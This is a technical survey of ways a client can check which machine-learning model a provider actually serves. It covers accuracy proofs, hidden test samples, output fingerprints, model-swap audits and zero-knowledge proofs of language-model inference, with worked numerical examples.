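| Qwen3-32B | BF16 original | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | Sable's integer model | +6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
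| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 original | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | Sable's integer model | +1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer model of Qwen2.5-32B predicts a different token from the original at 13.7% of positions, but it predicts the article's actual next token only slightly less often (60.4% instead of 62.0%). Most of the disagreements therefore do not reduce accuracy on balance. The task scores fall by at most 1.7 points.

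A reply can still change completely, because each token influences all the later ones. If disagreements occurred independently at 13.7% of positions, only about one reply in 19 would match the original for its first 20 tokens. Models' predictions tend to be more confident on text they generate than on Wikipedia articles, so real replies probably match for longer. Solberg also found a change of style, with the integer model beginning 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers by thinking aloud step by step, compared with 92 for the original Qwen3-32B.

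FlashProve's most likely token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of WikiText-2 text and 9.4% on another. These rates are lower than Sable's, but the models are different. According to Solberg, the FlashProve team ran no task benchmarks.

These figures make it harder to define a swap. Customers complain when a provider quietly serves an 8-bit version of a model. Yet on Qwen2.5-32B, the FP8 and INT8 versions are both closer to the original than the integer model that an honest provider would commit to with Sable. Solberg traces 37% of the perplexity gap on Qwen2.5-32B to rounding two intermediate values in the attention layers to 8 bits. Keeping 12 bits instead would multiply the proving time by an estimated 1.3 for 4,096 tokens and 1.7 for 16,384.

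The contract should therefore name the integer model and include its own test scores. It should also specify what happens when a value grows too large for the encoding, which can leave the integer model with no defined answer where the original has one. Solberg tested 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 adversarial sequences and found no input that caused this.

Sable's losses don't carry over directly to private inference, because Conan's 44-bit field allows much finer rounding than Sable's 8-bit weights. But Conan also runs an integer model, so a clinic that relies on published results should find out whether those results were measured on the integer model or the floating-point original.

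### Proving the accuracy of closed weights

Outsiders can't recompute a commitment to weights they have never seen. Chen and colleagues instead let the client check the model's accuracy. In Conan's first phase, the server commits to its weights and then proves in zero knowledge that they reach an agreed accuracy, such as 98%, on a set of labelled test samples.

The server sees the test samples, so this phase needs no garbled circuits or input encryption. The server alone runs the model on each sample, commits to the intermediate results with tags, and proves that each result follows from the previous ones. It proves the multiplications with QuickSilver's relation. For functions such as ReLU, the parties use Mystique's conversions between authenticated numbers and authenticated bits. They can then turn each comparison between a prediction and its label into an authenticated 1 or 0, add these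 up, and have the server prove that the total is high enough. The client learns only whether the model passed.

Mystique switches to floating-point numbers for the non-linear layers, which requires further conversions. Chen and colleagues use fixed-point numbers throughout to avoid them. This also lets the accuracy proof and the later queries use the same integer model, so the client doesn't have to worry about what the encoding changed.

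On the fast network, the commitment and the proof for a single test image took 58.5 seconds for the MNIST model and 70.6 seconds for the CIFAR-10 model. A useful test needs hundreds or thousands of images. At 70.6 seconds each, 1,000 images would take about 20 hours and 129 gigabytes of traffic, though the real figures should be lower because the server commits only once. Larger models take longer. Mystique needs 28 minutes to prove one ResNet-101 classification, so proving 1,000 of them one after another would take about 19 days.

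### Who picks the test samples

Chen and colleagues call the test set "client-chosen" in their introduction and overview, but their formal definition of the accuracy check refers to "public test samples" that are fixed in advance. Both can be true, since the client can choose the samples and then show them to the server. But the proof means little if the server sees the samples before it commits to a model.

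If the provider knows all 1,000 test scans and their labels, it can train a model to memorise them and answer "benign" to everything else. This model scores 100% on the test with a valid proof, and every later query runs on the committed weights, but its answers are useless for the client's patients.

The client therefore has to keep the samples to itself until it has the commitment. Conan's steps allow this order, but the formal definition does not require it, because it treats the samples as a parameter that both parties already know. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, make the order part of their protocol for auditing language models:

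1. The auditor announces what it will measure and which scores it will accept.
2. The company fixes the circuit that computes the score and commits to its weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and reveals them.
4. The company proves the score of the committed weights on those sequences.

The score can be the model's average prediction error, its performance on a task, or its behaviour on prompts it should refuse. The prototype covers the main operations of a language model. Proving these operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check the proofs in under half a second.

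Each set of samples works only once, because the provider can train its next version on them. A client that tests every new release needs fresh scans with reliable labels each time, and it has to show all of them to the provider.

The choice of test cases also matters to the provider, because a client who picks only the hardest ones can make a model that has the advertised 98% accuracy fail. The parties could instead agree on a large pool of cases that the provider has not seen and draw samples from it at random after the commitment. The measured accuracy then applies to patients like those in the pool. Accuracy on scans from one hospital's machine may be a poor guide to accuracy on scans from another's.

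### How many samples

A model's score on a small test depends heavily on luck. Suppose the provider claims 98% accuracy, but the committed model is right only 96% of the time. On 100 random samples, it passes a 98% threshold if it makes at most two mistakes. It makes none with probability 1.7%, one with 7.0% and two with 14.5%, so it passes about 23% of the time. On 1,000 samples, the threshold allows at most 20 mistakes, but the model makes 40 on average, so it passes less than 0.1% of the time.

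A 98% threshold is also unfair to an honest provider. A model that is right exactly 98% of the time fails about as often as it passes on a large test, because its score is equally likely to land a little below its true accuracy or a little above. A threshold halfway between the claimed accuracy and the accuracy that the client wants to rule out works better:

| Samples | Threshold | 98% model passes | 96% model passes |
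|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 68% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 56% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 99% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 97% | over 99% | 1% |

Repeated attempts weaken the test. If the provider can try a model with 96% accuracy ten times, each time on 100 fresh samples and with a 98% threshold, it passes at least once with probability 93%. Conan's proofs convince only the client who holds the key, so a provider that ran the 100-sample test once with each client would pass with almost a quarter of them. Those clients would not know that the provider had failed with others unless the other clients reported it.

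A perfect measurement of accuracy doesn't identify the model, since version 2 may pass too. This may not matter to a clinic that just wants correct diagnoses, and proof of accuracy on its own scans is arguably better evidence than a familiar name. It does matter if the clinic has validated version 3 alongside its other equipment, or if the two versions make different kinds of mistakes.

### Fairness and private test data

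A model can be accurate overall but much less accurate for some groups of people. *VerifyML* measures this difference with the empirical fairness gap, the largest difference in error rate between any two groups in the test set. If a model misclassifies 3 of 100 men and 9 of 100 women, the gap is 6 percentage points.

The accuracy gap between groups is less certain than the overall accuracy because each group is smaller than the whole test set. With 100 people in each group, a measured gap of 6 points has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 12 points.

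The fairness gap also misses some kinds of unfairness. *VerifyML* gives the example of COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. An investigation found that it wrongly labelled African-American defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Suppose a program makes ten mistakes per 100 people in each of two groups. In one group, eight are false alarms and two are missed reoffenders, and in the other the numbers are reversed. The gap is zero, although the first group has four times as many false alarms. A client who worries about this should compare false-alarm rates instead.

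In *VerifyML*, the client sends its test cases through an actively secure two-party protocol, receives the predictions, and works out the gap itself, without a zero-knowledge proof. The model's owner never sees the test cases, which matters for fairness tests because they may involve loan records, medical histories or criminal records. Because the owner can't train on test cases it hasn't seen, the client can use them again.

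With Conan, a client could do the same by sending its test cases as ordinary private queries. The server can't read the queries, so it can't tell test cases from real patients' data, and the commitment ensures that the results apply to later queries too. For the CIFAR-10 network, 1,000 such queries would take about 12 hours and 1.5 terabytes of communication on the fast network.

The provider may prefer the zero-knowledge proof because it gives the client one bit of information instead of 1,000 predictions that would help the client train a copy of the model. Liang and colleagues' protocol can also prove the difference in average prediction error between two groups without revealing individual predictions, but the provider then sees the test data.

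### An evaluator's signature

Clients would save a lot of work if one trusted evaluator tested the model for all of them. The regulator's signature on a certified model, mentioned earlier for Arc, is one version of this. An evaluator with access to the weights would proceed as follows:

1. The provider gives the evaluator the weights, the encoding program and the salt.
2. The evaluator encodes the weights and checks that they produce the published commitment.
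3. It tests the resulting integer model.
4. It signs a statement with the commitment, the version name, the tests, the scores and the date.

A client checks the signature and links its session to the signed commitment. The tests need no cryptography, so they run at ordinary speed and the evaluator can use far more than 1,000 samples. The evaluator can also compare version 3 with earlier versions and check the developer's records before putting the name in the statement.

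Access to the weights also helps with checking claims about size. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a valid proof over private committed weights does not establish how much computation the model really needs. The paper describes this as a limit on what such proofs guarantee, not a flaw in their soundness. A client who pays extra for a "400-billion-parameter model" should therefore ask for evidence of its performance, or for an evaluator who has examined the weights.

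The signature is only as reliable as the evaluator. A careless evaluator might test the floating-point model and sign a commitment to an integer version it never ran. An evaluator that depends on the provider's fees might be lenient. Providers may also refuse to hand over their weights because a thief could copy them.

An evaluator without the weights can still test the model, but ordinary access through the provider's website is not enough, because the provider could send requests from the evaluator's account to a better model. The evaluator should instead connect as a client of the private-inference service, link its session to the published commitment, and then run its tests. Or it could run Liang and colleagues' protocol and sign the proven score. Clients could check the proof themselves, but they would still have to trust that the evaluator revealed the test sequences only after the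 provider had committed.

### Proofs of training

A model's name can also refer to its origin. A provider might advertise version 3 as the result of running a certain training program on a certain collection of scans. Liang and colleagues describe earlier systems that can prove such claims. The provider commits to the dataset and the final weights, then proves in zero knowledge that running the training program on that dataset produces those weights.

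Such proofs are far too slow for large models, because they have to cover every training step. One system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image classifier. Proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Another system proves that training protected the privacy of the people in the data, and takes around 100 hours even for CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues call their protocol a proof of training, but it avoids these delays by proving only how the finished model performs. It would accept a model with the right score whatever data the company had used.

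A full training proof would rule out an older version or an inferior copy, provided the statement being proved fixes the random choices made during training as well as the data. But the provider also chooses which dataset to commit to and what to call it, so someone would still have to check that the dataset is what the provider says it is. A hospital that contributed scans could check that its own files are in the committed collection, but someone would have to vouch for the rest. The clinic would still need to test whether training on those scans had produced an accurate model.

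## Detecting a swap with test queries and fingerprints

A client can also look for a swap without commitments, tags or proofs, either by sending inputs whose correct answers it knows or by comparing the server's outputs with those of the advertised model. But the client only learns about the outputs it tested, and the provider can still change the model afterwards.

### Test samples hidden among real queries

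Fusion, the system by Dong and colleagues, takes advantage of the fact that the server in private inference can't read its inputs. The client puts test samples in the same batch as its real queries, and the server can't tell which are which. Let R be the number of real queries, B the number of copies of each, and T the number of public samples, whose correct labels the client knows. The protocol has four steps:

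1. The client makes B copies of each query, adds the T public samples, and shuffles all RB + T inputs.
2. The parties run a semi-honest protocol on every input, and only the client learns the results.
3. The client works out how many of the public samples the model labelled correctly. If the share is below an agreed threshold, such as 95%, it rejects the batch.
4. The client checks that all B copies of each query got the same answer. If any copies differ, it rejects the batch.

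The client needs the copies because it doesn't know the right answers to its real queries. To make the client accept a wrong diagnosis, the server must return the same wrong diagnosis for every copy of that scan without tampering with the other inputs. It can only guess where the copies are, because the client encrypts each one afresh so that the ciphertexts look unrelated.

Suppose the client has two queries, makes two copies of each, and adds two public samples. A server that tampers with two of the six inputs can choose from 15 pairs. Only 2 of these pairs consist of both copies of one query, so the server escapes detection with probability 2/15. To change the answers to both queries, it would have to pick the one right set of four inputs out of 15, which has probability 1/15.

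In general, a server that wants to change the answers to i queries has to pick iB inputs. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, there are C(RB + T, iB) possible choices, and C(R, i) of them consist of complete sets of copies. The server therefore escapes with this probability:

C(R, i) / C(RB + T, iB)

Dong and colleagues prove that, when T is at least B, the server does best by changing the answer to a single query. Its chance of success is then at most R / C(RB + T, B). In one of their settings, the client has 512 queries (R), makes 5 copies of each (B), and adds 100 public samples (T), for 2,660 inputs in total. There are about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> ways to choose five of these inputs, and 512 of those ways pick all five copies of one query. The server's chance is therefore about one in 2.2 trillion, which meets the target of 2<sup>−40</sup>.

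### A weaker model for the whole batch

This calculation assumes the server gives wrong answers to the inputs it picks and right answers to all the others. If the server instead runs version 2 on the whole batch, all the copies agree, and only the accuracy check can catch the swap.

With 100 public samples, that check is imprecise. In tests on six datasets, Dong and colleagues found that a model's measured accuracy varied by about two percentage points above or below its accuracy on a large test set. Weaker models therefore sometimes pass by luck, as they can with Conan's accuracy proof, and an equally accurate version 2 passes as often as version 3.

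The provider can also download the public samples and train a model to memorise them. The client would be safer using labelled scans that have never been public. It can reuse these scans because the server never sees them.

### Batch sizes and running times

Each real query requires B + T/R inferences on average. Larger batches are more efficient because they spread the public samples over more queries and need fewer copies of each query. The table shows Dong and colleagues' results for ResNet50, an image classifier, over a simulated long-distance connection of 44 megabytes per second. Each of the four batches includes 100 public samples.

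| Real queries | Copies of each | Inferences per query | Time per query | Data per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 20.5 | 34.2 minutes | 39.9 GiB |
| 32 | 7 | 10.1 | 16.9 minutes | 19.7 GiB |
| 128 | 6 | 6.8 | 11.3 minutes | 13.2 GiB |
| 512 | 5 | 5.2 | 8.7 minutes | 10.1 GiB |

At 8.7 minutes per query, the batch of 512 takes about three days and uses 5.6 terabytes of traffic, and the client can't trust any answer until it has checked the whole batch. A clinic with a single urgent scan would need 9 copies and 100 public samples to reach the same security level, or 109 inferences for one answer.

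Dong and colleagues also compared Fusion with the actively secure system LevioSA on 1,845 speech samples and a four-layer network. Fusion ran 48 times faster and used 31 times less communication, even though it performed 9,325 inferences. Much of this advantage comes from Cheetah, the fast semi-honest protocol that Fusion used. For ResNet50, Fusion with batches of 512 was 1.18 times faster than CrypTFlow2, an older semi-honest protocol, on the long-distance connection. However, Fusion needs about five times as many inferences per query as Cheetah alone.

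### Whether the query stays private

Fusion checks only the server's answers, so it would not detect the attack on DELPHI that Chen and colleagues describe, in which the server learns about the query but still returns the right answer.

Dong and colleagues accept that privacy depends on the underlying protocol. They advise against designs like DELPHI, in which the server garbles the circuits, and recommend protocols based on secret sharing, such as Cheetah. The server in those protocols sees only randomly masked values, so they argue that if it deviates from the protocol, it can spoil the results but can't read the query. This addresses the specific attack on DELPHI, but the argument is informal. In their security proof, they also assume that the underlying protocol is private, although it is proven secure only against servers that follow it.

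Rejecting a batch can also leak information. If a server tampers with the computation so that the answer changes only for certain inputs, it learns from the client's rejection that the batch contained such an input. Fusion is a reasonable choice for a client that sends large batches and mainly worries about wrong answers, but a clinic that expects its provider to try to read the scans needs an actively secure protocol.

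### Test tokens hidden inside a prompt

In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) hide the test inside a single query. They consider a user who wants to run an open-weight language model but lacks the hardware. The weights are public, so private inference only has to hide the prompt.

One method uses a table of three-token sequences and the model's logits for them. Logits are the scores a model gives to every possible next token. The user picks a sequence at random and inserts its three tokens at random positions in the prompt. An attention mask, which controls which tokens can influence each other, keeps these test tokens separate from the rest of the prompt. The user then compares the logits returned for the test tokens with those in the table.

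Even small changes to the model were easy to detect. When Pal and colleagues ran the same model with different batch sizes, the logits differed by at most 10.9 in total. A single step of fine-tuning on one text changed them by at least 471, and 8-bit quantization changed them by at least 3,499. Pal and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 15 to 20. These measurements come from ordinary, unencrypted runs, but private inference runs an integer model, whose logits differ slightly, so the table would probably have to come from that model.

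In a 100-token prompt, a provider has about a one in 177,000 chance of guessing all three test positions. But if it runs the right model on a random half of the tokens, that half will include all three test tokens about one time in eight. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against using this version alone with protocols based on secret sharing, where the provider can process some positions and skip others.

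Their second version tests every token. The user picks one of 100 noise patterns and mixes it into the prompt with a small trained layer. A second trained layer uses the model's output at each token to estimate which pattern the user picked. A provider that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of matching the pattern there. On a model with 1 billion weights, the estimates were right about 99% of the time, and the noise did not make the model worse at predicting text.

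However, the user is supposed to reject the output if the estimate is wrong for any token. If the errors were independent, an honest provider would pass only 28% of the time on a 128-token prompt. The user would have to tolerate some errors, which would also help a cheating provider.

The tests add only three tokens to the prompt, so almost all the running time comes from the private inference. Pal and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on a 128-token prompt using SIGMA, in which two parties compute on secret shares. Generating one token took 22 seconds, and generating 100 took 38 minutes. zkLLM, a system for zero-knowledge proofs of inference, needed about ten hours to prove 100 tokens, but its guarantee doesn't depend on statistics or on parties refusing to collude.

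Those are substantial assumptions. If the two parties in SIGMA pool their shares, they can read the prompt and find the test tokens. The user must also trust whoever computed the table and trained the two layers. If the model's weights are private, only the provider or an evaluator with access to them could compute the table.

### Evidence from the text alone

Customers of ordinary services usually get only text back, which reveals much less than logits do. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the replies of four language models from those of their 8-bit versions. For every model, the accuracy was between 48% and 52%, about the same as chance. Benchmarks were little better at telling the versions apart. On MMLU, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%.

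They also tried model equality testing, which checks whether two collections of replies come from the same distribution. When only 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version, the test detected the swap about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are better evidence, but many providers don't disclose them, and the auditor also needs a reference copy of the model.

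*API-TAIL* describes a more sensitive test for auditors who have the weights. The auditor runs the advertised model on each reply and measures how improbable the reply's tokens are under that model. Honest providers differ in settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are, so the test first finds the temperature that best fits all the replies together. It then counts the replies that are still unusually improbable and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would explain.

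The table shows how often the test flagged a service that advertised Qwen3.8-27B but answered some requests with another model. Each audit used 200 requests, with replies of up to 400 tokens.

| Substitute | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller model, same family) | 69% | 99% | 100% |
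| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from a third party | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Across 26 honest services for two models, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The previous release was the hardest substitute to detect, and that is the kind of swap that worries the clinic. Quantized models can also pass, because the test treats some low-precision versions as acceptable. Three services that ran Qwen3.8-27B with 4-bit weights passed almost every audit.

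### When rare swaps go unseen

An audit can't detect a swap if the right model answers every test request. If a provider swaps the model on one request in a thousand, an auditor who sends 200 test requests has an 82% chance of getting no swapped replies. If the provider swaps it on one in a hundred, the auditor would get about two swapped replies on average. In the setting shown in the table, *API-TAIL* flags a service only if more than five replies are unusual, so it would almost certainly miss the swaps. Conan checks every query, so a swap is no harder to detect when swaps are rare.

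The number of requests an audit needs depends on how much the two models' replies differ. If the substitute often gives replies that the advertised model almost never gives, one such reply is strong evidence of a swap. The auditor has to send enough requests to get one, so halving the swap rate doubles the number needed. If both models give the same replies with slightly different frequencies, the auditor has to detect a small shift in noisy counts, and halving the swap rate quadruples the number needed.

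Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) derive both rules for their audit, IRIS, in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*. The auditor prompts a service for random numbers or strings, because each model's attempts at randomness are biased in their own way. This requires a trusted source of replies from the advertised model, but not its weights. Across 17 commercial and open models, it typically took about 8 requests to tell an honest service from one that swapped 40% of its replies, 32 at 10%, and 64 at 5%.

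With 80 requests and 30% of replies swapped, IRIS detected 85% of the swaps on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which Zhang and colleagues set aside as too hard to tell apart, partly because some of the models were closely related. They also cite work showing that someone can fine-tune a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests.

Private inference would make such audits harder to evade. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the right model, which it can't do if it can't read the prompts. But the audits would take much longer. At the speed Pal and colleagues measured, 200 replies of 100 tokens each would take more than five days. And if version 3 exists only on the provider's servers, the clinic has neither the weights nor trusted replies to compare with.

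### Fingerprints of intermediate values

A cooperating provider can supply better evidence than the text of its replies. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record a short fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes while generating a reply. A verifier with the same weights runs the model on the prompt and reply and compares its own activations with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences between chips.

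The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the raw values would need. In Ong and colleagues' tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Verification is faster than generation because the verifier has the whole reply and can process its tokens in parallel, while the provider had to produce them one at a time.

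*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained partly on text generated by computers that its developers did not control. The developers used TOPLOC to check that text up to 100 times faster than it was generated. They could save more time by checking only a random sample, since the computers' operators were rewarded for valid work and penalized for invalid work. A verifier that checks 10% of the batches misses a single bad batch 90% of the time, but if there are 44 bad batches, it misses all of them only about 1% of the time.

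*DiFR* (2025) proposes a similar check in which the two sides first agree on the weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed that determines the random choices in sampling. The verifier then reruns the model on the prompt and reply and tests whether rounding alone could explain any differences. Because the verifier knows the seed, it can also detect a wrong temperature.

Both methods require the verifier to have the weights and see the prompt, so a clinic can't use them to check private queries to a private model. The server also couldn't record an ordinary fingerprint during private inference, because it holds only random-looking shares of the activations. An evaluator with access to the weights could use fingerprints to check replies to its own unencrypted test prompts, but that wouldn't show which model answers the clinic's encrypted queries.

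## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A client can check a zero-knowledge proof of inference without the model's weights, unlike a verifier who checks fingerprints. But the server still reads the query, because it runs the model in the ordinary way. It returns the answer and then produces the proof.

### What the server proves

The client knows the model's architecture, the prompt x, the answer y and the published commitment C. The server proves that it knows weights W that open C, and that the architecture with those weights turns x into y.

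The server must prove that it has such weights, not just that they exist. Many models share each short commitment, so some set of weights almost certainly opens C and turns x into y, even if y is nonsense. Security proofs therefore show that a server must have the weights to produce a valid proof. Because the commitment is binding, these can only be the weights it committed to.

For a language model, the statement being proved has to cover more than the arithmetic. In Sable, Solberg includes the rule for choosing each token, the tokens that end a reply, and the maximum length. Without a stopping rule, the first half of a valid reply would also be valid, and a server could save money by cutting replies short.

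Models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the statement must also fix the random choices. The client sends a random number, and both sides hash it with the commitment, the prompt and the settings to get a seed. Suppose three tokens have the integer probabilities 5, 3 and 2, and the seed produces the fraction 0.62. Multiplying the fraction by the total, 10, and rounding down gives 6. The first token covers 0 to 4, the second 5 to 7, and the third 8 and 9, so the reply must continue with the second token. A server could still refuse to answer until a client's number produces a favorable seed, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

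In Sable, the client must tokenize the text itself and see the whole token sequence, including any instructions the provider adds before the user's text. Otherwise the proof would be about a different prompt.

Once the reply exists, the server can process the prompt and reply together in a single pass, as a TOPLOC verifier does, and get the same scores as during generation. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the reply has 200, the pass covers 1,199 positions, because the last reply token is never an input to the model. The proof covers this pass and the choice of the 200 tokens.

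### Reducing a matrix product to one number

Matrix products make up most of a network's arithmetic. The sumcheck protocol lets the client check a product with very little computation, leaving only one claim about the weights to verify.

Suppose a layer's weight matrix W has the rows (5, 3) and (2, 4), and the layer processes two tokens, represented by the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) of a matrix X. The server claims that the product Y = X·W has the rows (9, 11) and (23, 25). The protocol works modulo a prime, again 101 here, but these numbers are all below 101, so they stay the same.

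The protocol treats each matrix as a function, called its multilinear extension, that is also defined between and beyond the matrix's rows and columns. The rows and columns are numbered 0 and 1. "Row 3" is then row 0 multiplied by 1 − 3 = −2, plus row 1 multiplied by 3. Columns work the same way. Row 3 of Y is −2 × (9, 11) + 3 × (23, 25) = (51, 53), and its value at column 5 is −4 × 51 + 5 × 53 = 61.

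The check then goes as follows:

1. The client picks row 3 and column 5 at random and calculates Y's value there, 61.
2. If Y is correct, row 3 of X times column 5 of W must also give 61. Row 3 of X is (7, 8), which the client can calculate. Column 5 of W is (−5, 12), which it can't, because it doesn't have the weights.
3. The server replaces each pair with a straight line. The line 7 + k passes through 7 at k = 0 and 8 at k = 1, and −5 + 17k passes through −5 and 12. The server multiplies them and sends the result, g(k) = 17k² + 114k − 35.
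4. The client checks that g(0) + g(1) = −35 + 96 = 61.
5. The client picks k = 2 at random. There, g is 261 and the line for X is 9. Since 261 = 9 × 29, the value of W at row 2 and column 5 must be 29.
6. The server opens the commitment at that point and proves that the value is 29.

Suppose the server ran the layer with a weight of 6 instead of 5. Y would have the rows (10, 11) and (26, 25), and its value at the chosen point would be 33. If the server follows the remaining steps with that weight, it sends (7 + k)(−9 + 21k), which passes the check in step 4. But step 5 then requires W to have the value 33 at row 2 and column 5. The committed weights give 29, so the server can't open the commitment to 33.

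The server could send a different polynomial in step 3, but only before it learns k. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so this cheat succeeds with probability at most 2/101. The wrong Y could also match the correct one at the point picked in step 1, again with probability at most 2/101.

Larger matrices take more rounds, because each round halves the number of terms in the sum. According to Liang and colleagues, the probability that a false claim survives is at most the number of rounds times the degree of the polynomials, divided by the size of the field. Many of the matrix products in Qwen2.5-32B have sums of 5,120 terms, which take 13 rounds. Sable draws its random points from a field of about 2<sup>124</sup> elements, so a false claim survives those rounds with probability below 2<sup>−119</sup>.

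The server can prove the product is correct without repeating the multiplication. For 4,096 tokens and a matrix of 5,120 by 27,648 weights, computing the product takes about 580 billion multiplications. Combining the rows of X and the columns of W, which is most of the computation in the sumcheck, takes about 160 million.

The client can calculate row 3 of X only in the first layer, where X comes from the prompt. In later layers, X is the output of the previous layer, so step 5 leaves a claim about that output as well as one about the weights. The proof works backwards through the network, turning each claim about an output into claims about earlier values, until it reaches the prompt. Liang and colleagues note that sumcheck makes a claim smaller but never verifies it, so the opening of the commitment has to do that.

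In practice, the server generates the random numbers that the client would otherwise pick by hashing everything in the proof so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Anyone can repeat the hashes and check the proof at any time. But a cheating server can privately try many versions of a false proof until the hashes let one pass, so the chance of success on each attempt must be small enough to withstand an enormous number of attempts.

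### Rounding and lookup tables

Sumcheck handles sums and products, but a network also rounds numbers and applies functions such as ReLU. In the toy layer at the start, the protocol rounded 10/4 down to 2. A server can prove this by giving a quotient q and a remainder s such that 10 = 4q + s.

That equation isn't enough when the arithmetic is modulo 101. A quotient q = 53 and a remainder s = 0 also satisfy it, because 4 × 53 = 212, which is 10 modulo 101. The server also has to prove that s is between 0 and 3 and that q is between 0 and 24. Then 4q + s is at most 99, so it can't wrap around.

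This is a bigger concern for Sable than for older systems. Sable uses a 31-bit prime because graphics processors calculate quickly with numbers of that size. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2<sup>29</sup>, a quarter of the prime, so Solberg has to prove bounds for every step. The bounds assume that each committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for an open model, but the provider of a closed model would have to prove it once per release.

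Lookup tables enforce such ranges and also handle the non-linear functions. A public table lists every allowed input with its correct output, and the server proves that each pair it used is in the table. A table for ReLU on the integers from −2 to 2 contains the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2).

Sable proves this with a method called LogUp. The client picks a random multiplier, say 10, and turns each pair into the single number input + 10 × output. The table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. If the network applied ReLU to 2, 2 and −1, the server used the table's 22 twice and its −1 once, and the two sides of this equation are equal for any Z:

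1/(Z − 22) + 1/(Z − 22) + 1/(Z + 1) = 2/(Z − 22) + 1/(Z + 1)

The left side has one term for each use of ReLU. The right side has one term for each table row the server used, with the number of uses as the numerator. If the server had claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, that pair would have become 9, and no term on the right could match 1/(Z − 9). The client tests the equation at a random Z, which the server must not know when it commits to its pairs and counts. Real sums have billions of terms, so the server also proves the totals with sumcheck.

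The method works only if the number of lookups stays below the prime. Modulo 101, a wrong value that appears 101 times adds 101/(Z − 9), which is zero, so the error goes undetected. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, but running Qwen2.5-32B on 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups. Solberg splits them into chunks of at most 1.1 billion and counts each chunk separately.

### Why openings can leak the weights

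The value 29 in the example reveals something about the weights, because it equals 4 × 5 − 5 × 3 − 8 × 2 + 10 × 4. Each proof that opens the commitment at a new point gives the client another equation of this kind. Four equations are usually enough to solve for all four weights.

Checking an opening can leak more. FlashProve and Sable commit to the weights with hash functions instead of the elliptic curves that KZG uses. The provider treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at twice as many positions as there are weights. For weights of 5 and 3, the polynomial 5 + 3z has the values 8, 11, 14 and 17 at positions 1 to 4. The provider hashes these values into a Merkle tree, and every proof reveals a few of them at random positions. But a client can work out both weights from any two of the four values. For example, 8 and 11 show that the polynomial rises by 3 at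 each step, so its value at position 0 is 5.

Solberg calculates how quickly Sable would expose a closed model. Sable divides the weights into columns of about 8.4 million weights, and each proof reveals 612 of the 16.8 million values computed from a column. A client needs half of those values to solve for the weights. Because some positions are revealed more than once, collecting that many takes about 19,000 proofs. At Sable's estimated cost of 6.4 cents per proof, a provider would reveal its whole model after spending about $1,200 on proofs. Clients could also pool the values they received. Solberg therefore recommends Sable in its current form only for models with open weights.

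The standard remedy is to add random coefficients to the polynomial. Adding a random coefficient of 7 gives 5 + 3z + 7z², whose value at position 1 is 15. That value alone reveals nothing about the weights, because any pair of weights could produce it with some random coefficient. A second value would reveal something about them. The provider can safely reveal more values if it adds more random coefficients, but any given number of coefficients protects only a limited number of values.

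FlashProve's commitment hides the weights for only a limited number of proofs. Solberg gives the cap as 688,127 batches, which is 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch. Pogorelec (2026) reports a similar figure, 16 million, in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One GPU would take almost five years to reach the cap, but a provider with 1,000 GPUs producing proofs would reach it in under two days.

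The provider then has to make a new commitment, which takes about 39 minutes to compute. The larger problem is that the old and new commitments look unrelated, like separately salted hashes, so clients can't tell whether the model has changed. The provider would have to prove that both commitments contain the same weights, or have an evaluator check a supply of commitments in advance.

Song designed FlashProve-Next to avoid the cap. The server checks the revealed positions inside the zero-knowledge proof, so the client never sees their values and the provider can use one commitment for any number of proofs.

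### From GPT-2 to larger models

zkLLM, from 2024, combined sumcheck for matrix products with lookup tables and a special protocol for attention. It proved models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per inference. In 2025, zkGPT proved GPT-2, a much smaller model, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Both systems use primes of around 255 bits. Numbers in a network never come close to wrapping around such a prime, but calculating with them is slower.

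In February 2026, Pal and colleagues, citing zkLLM, still described the best proofs for language models as thousands of times slower than plain inference. They concluded that proofs were infeasible for large models.

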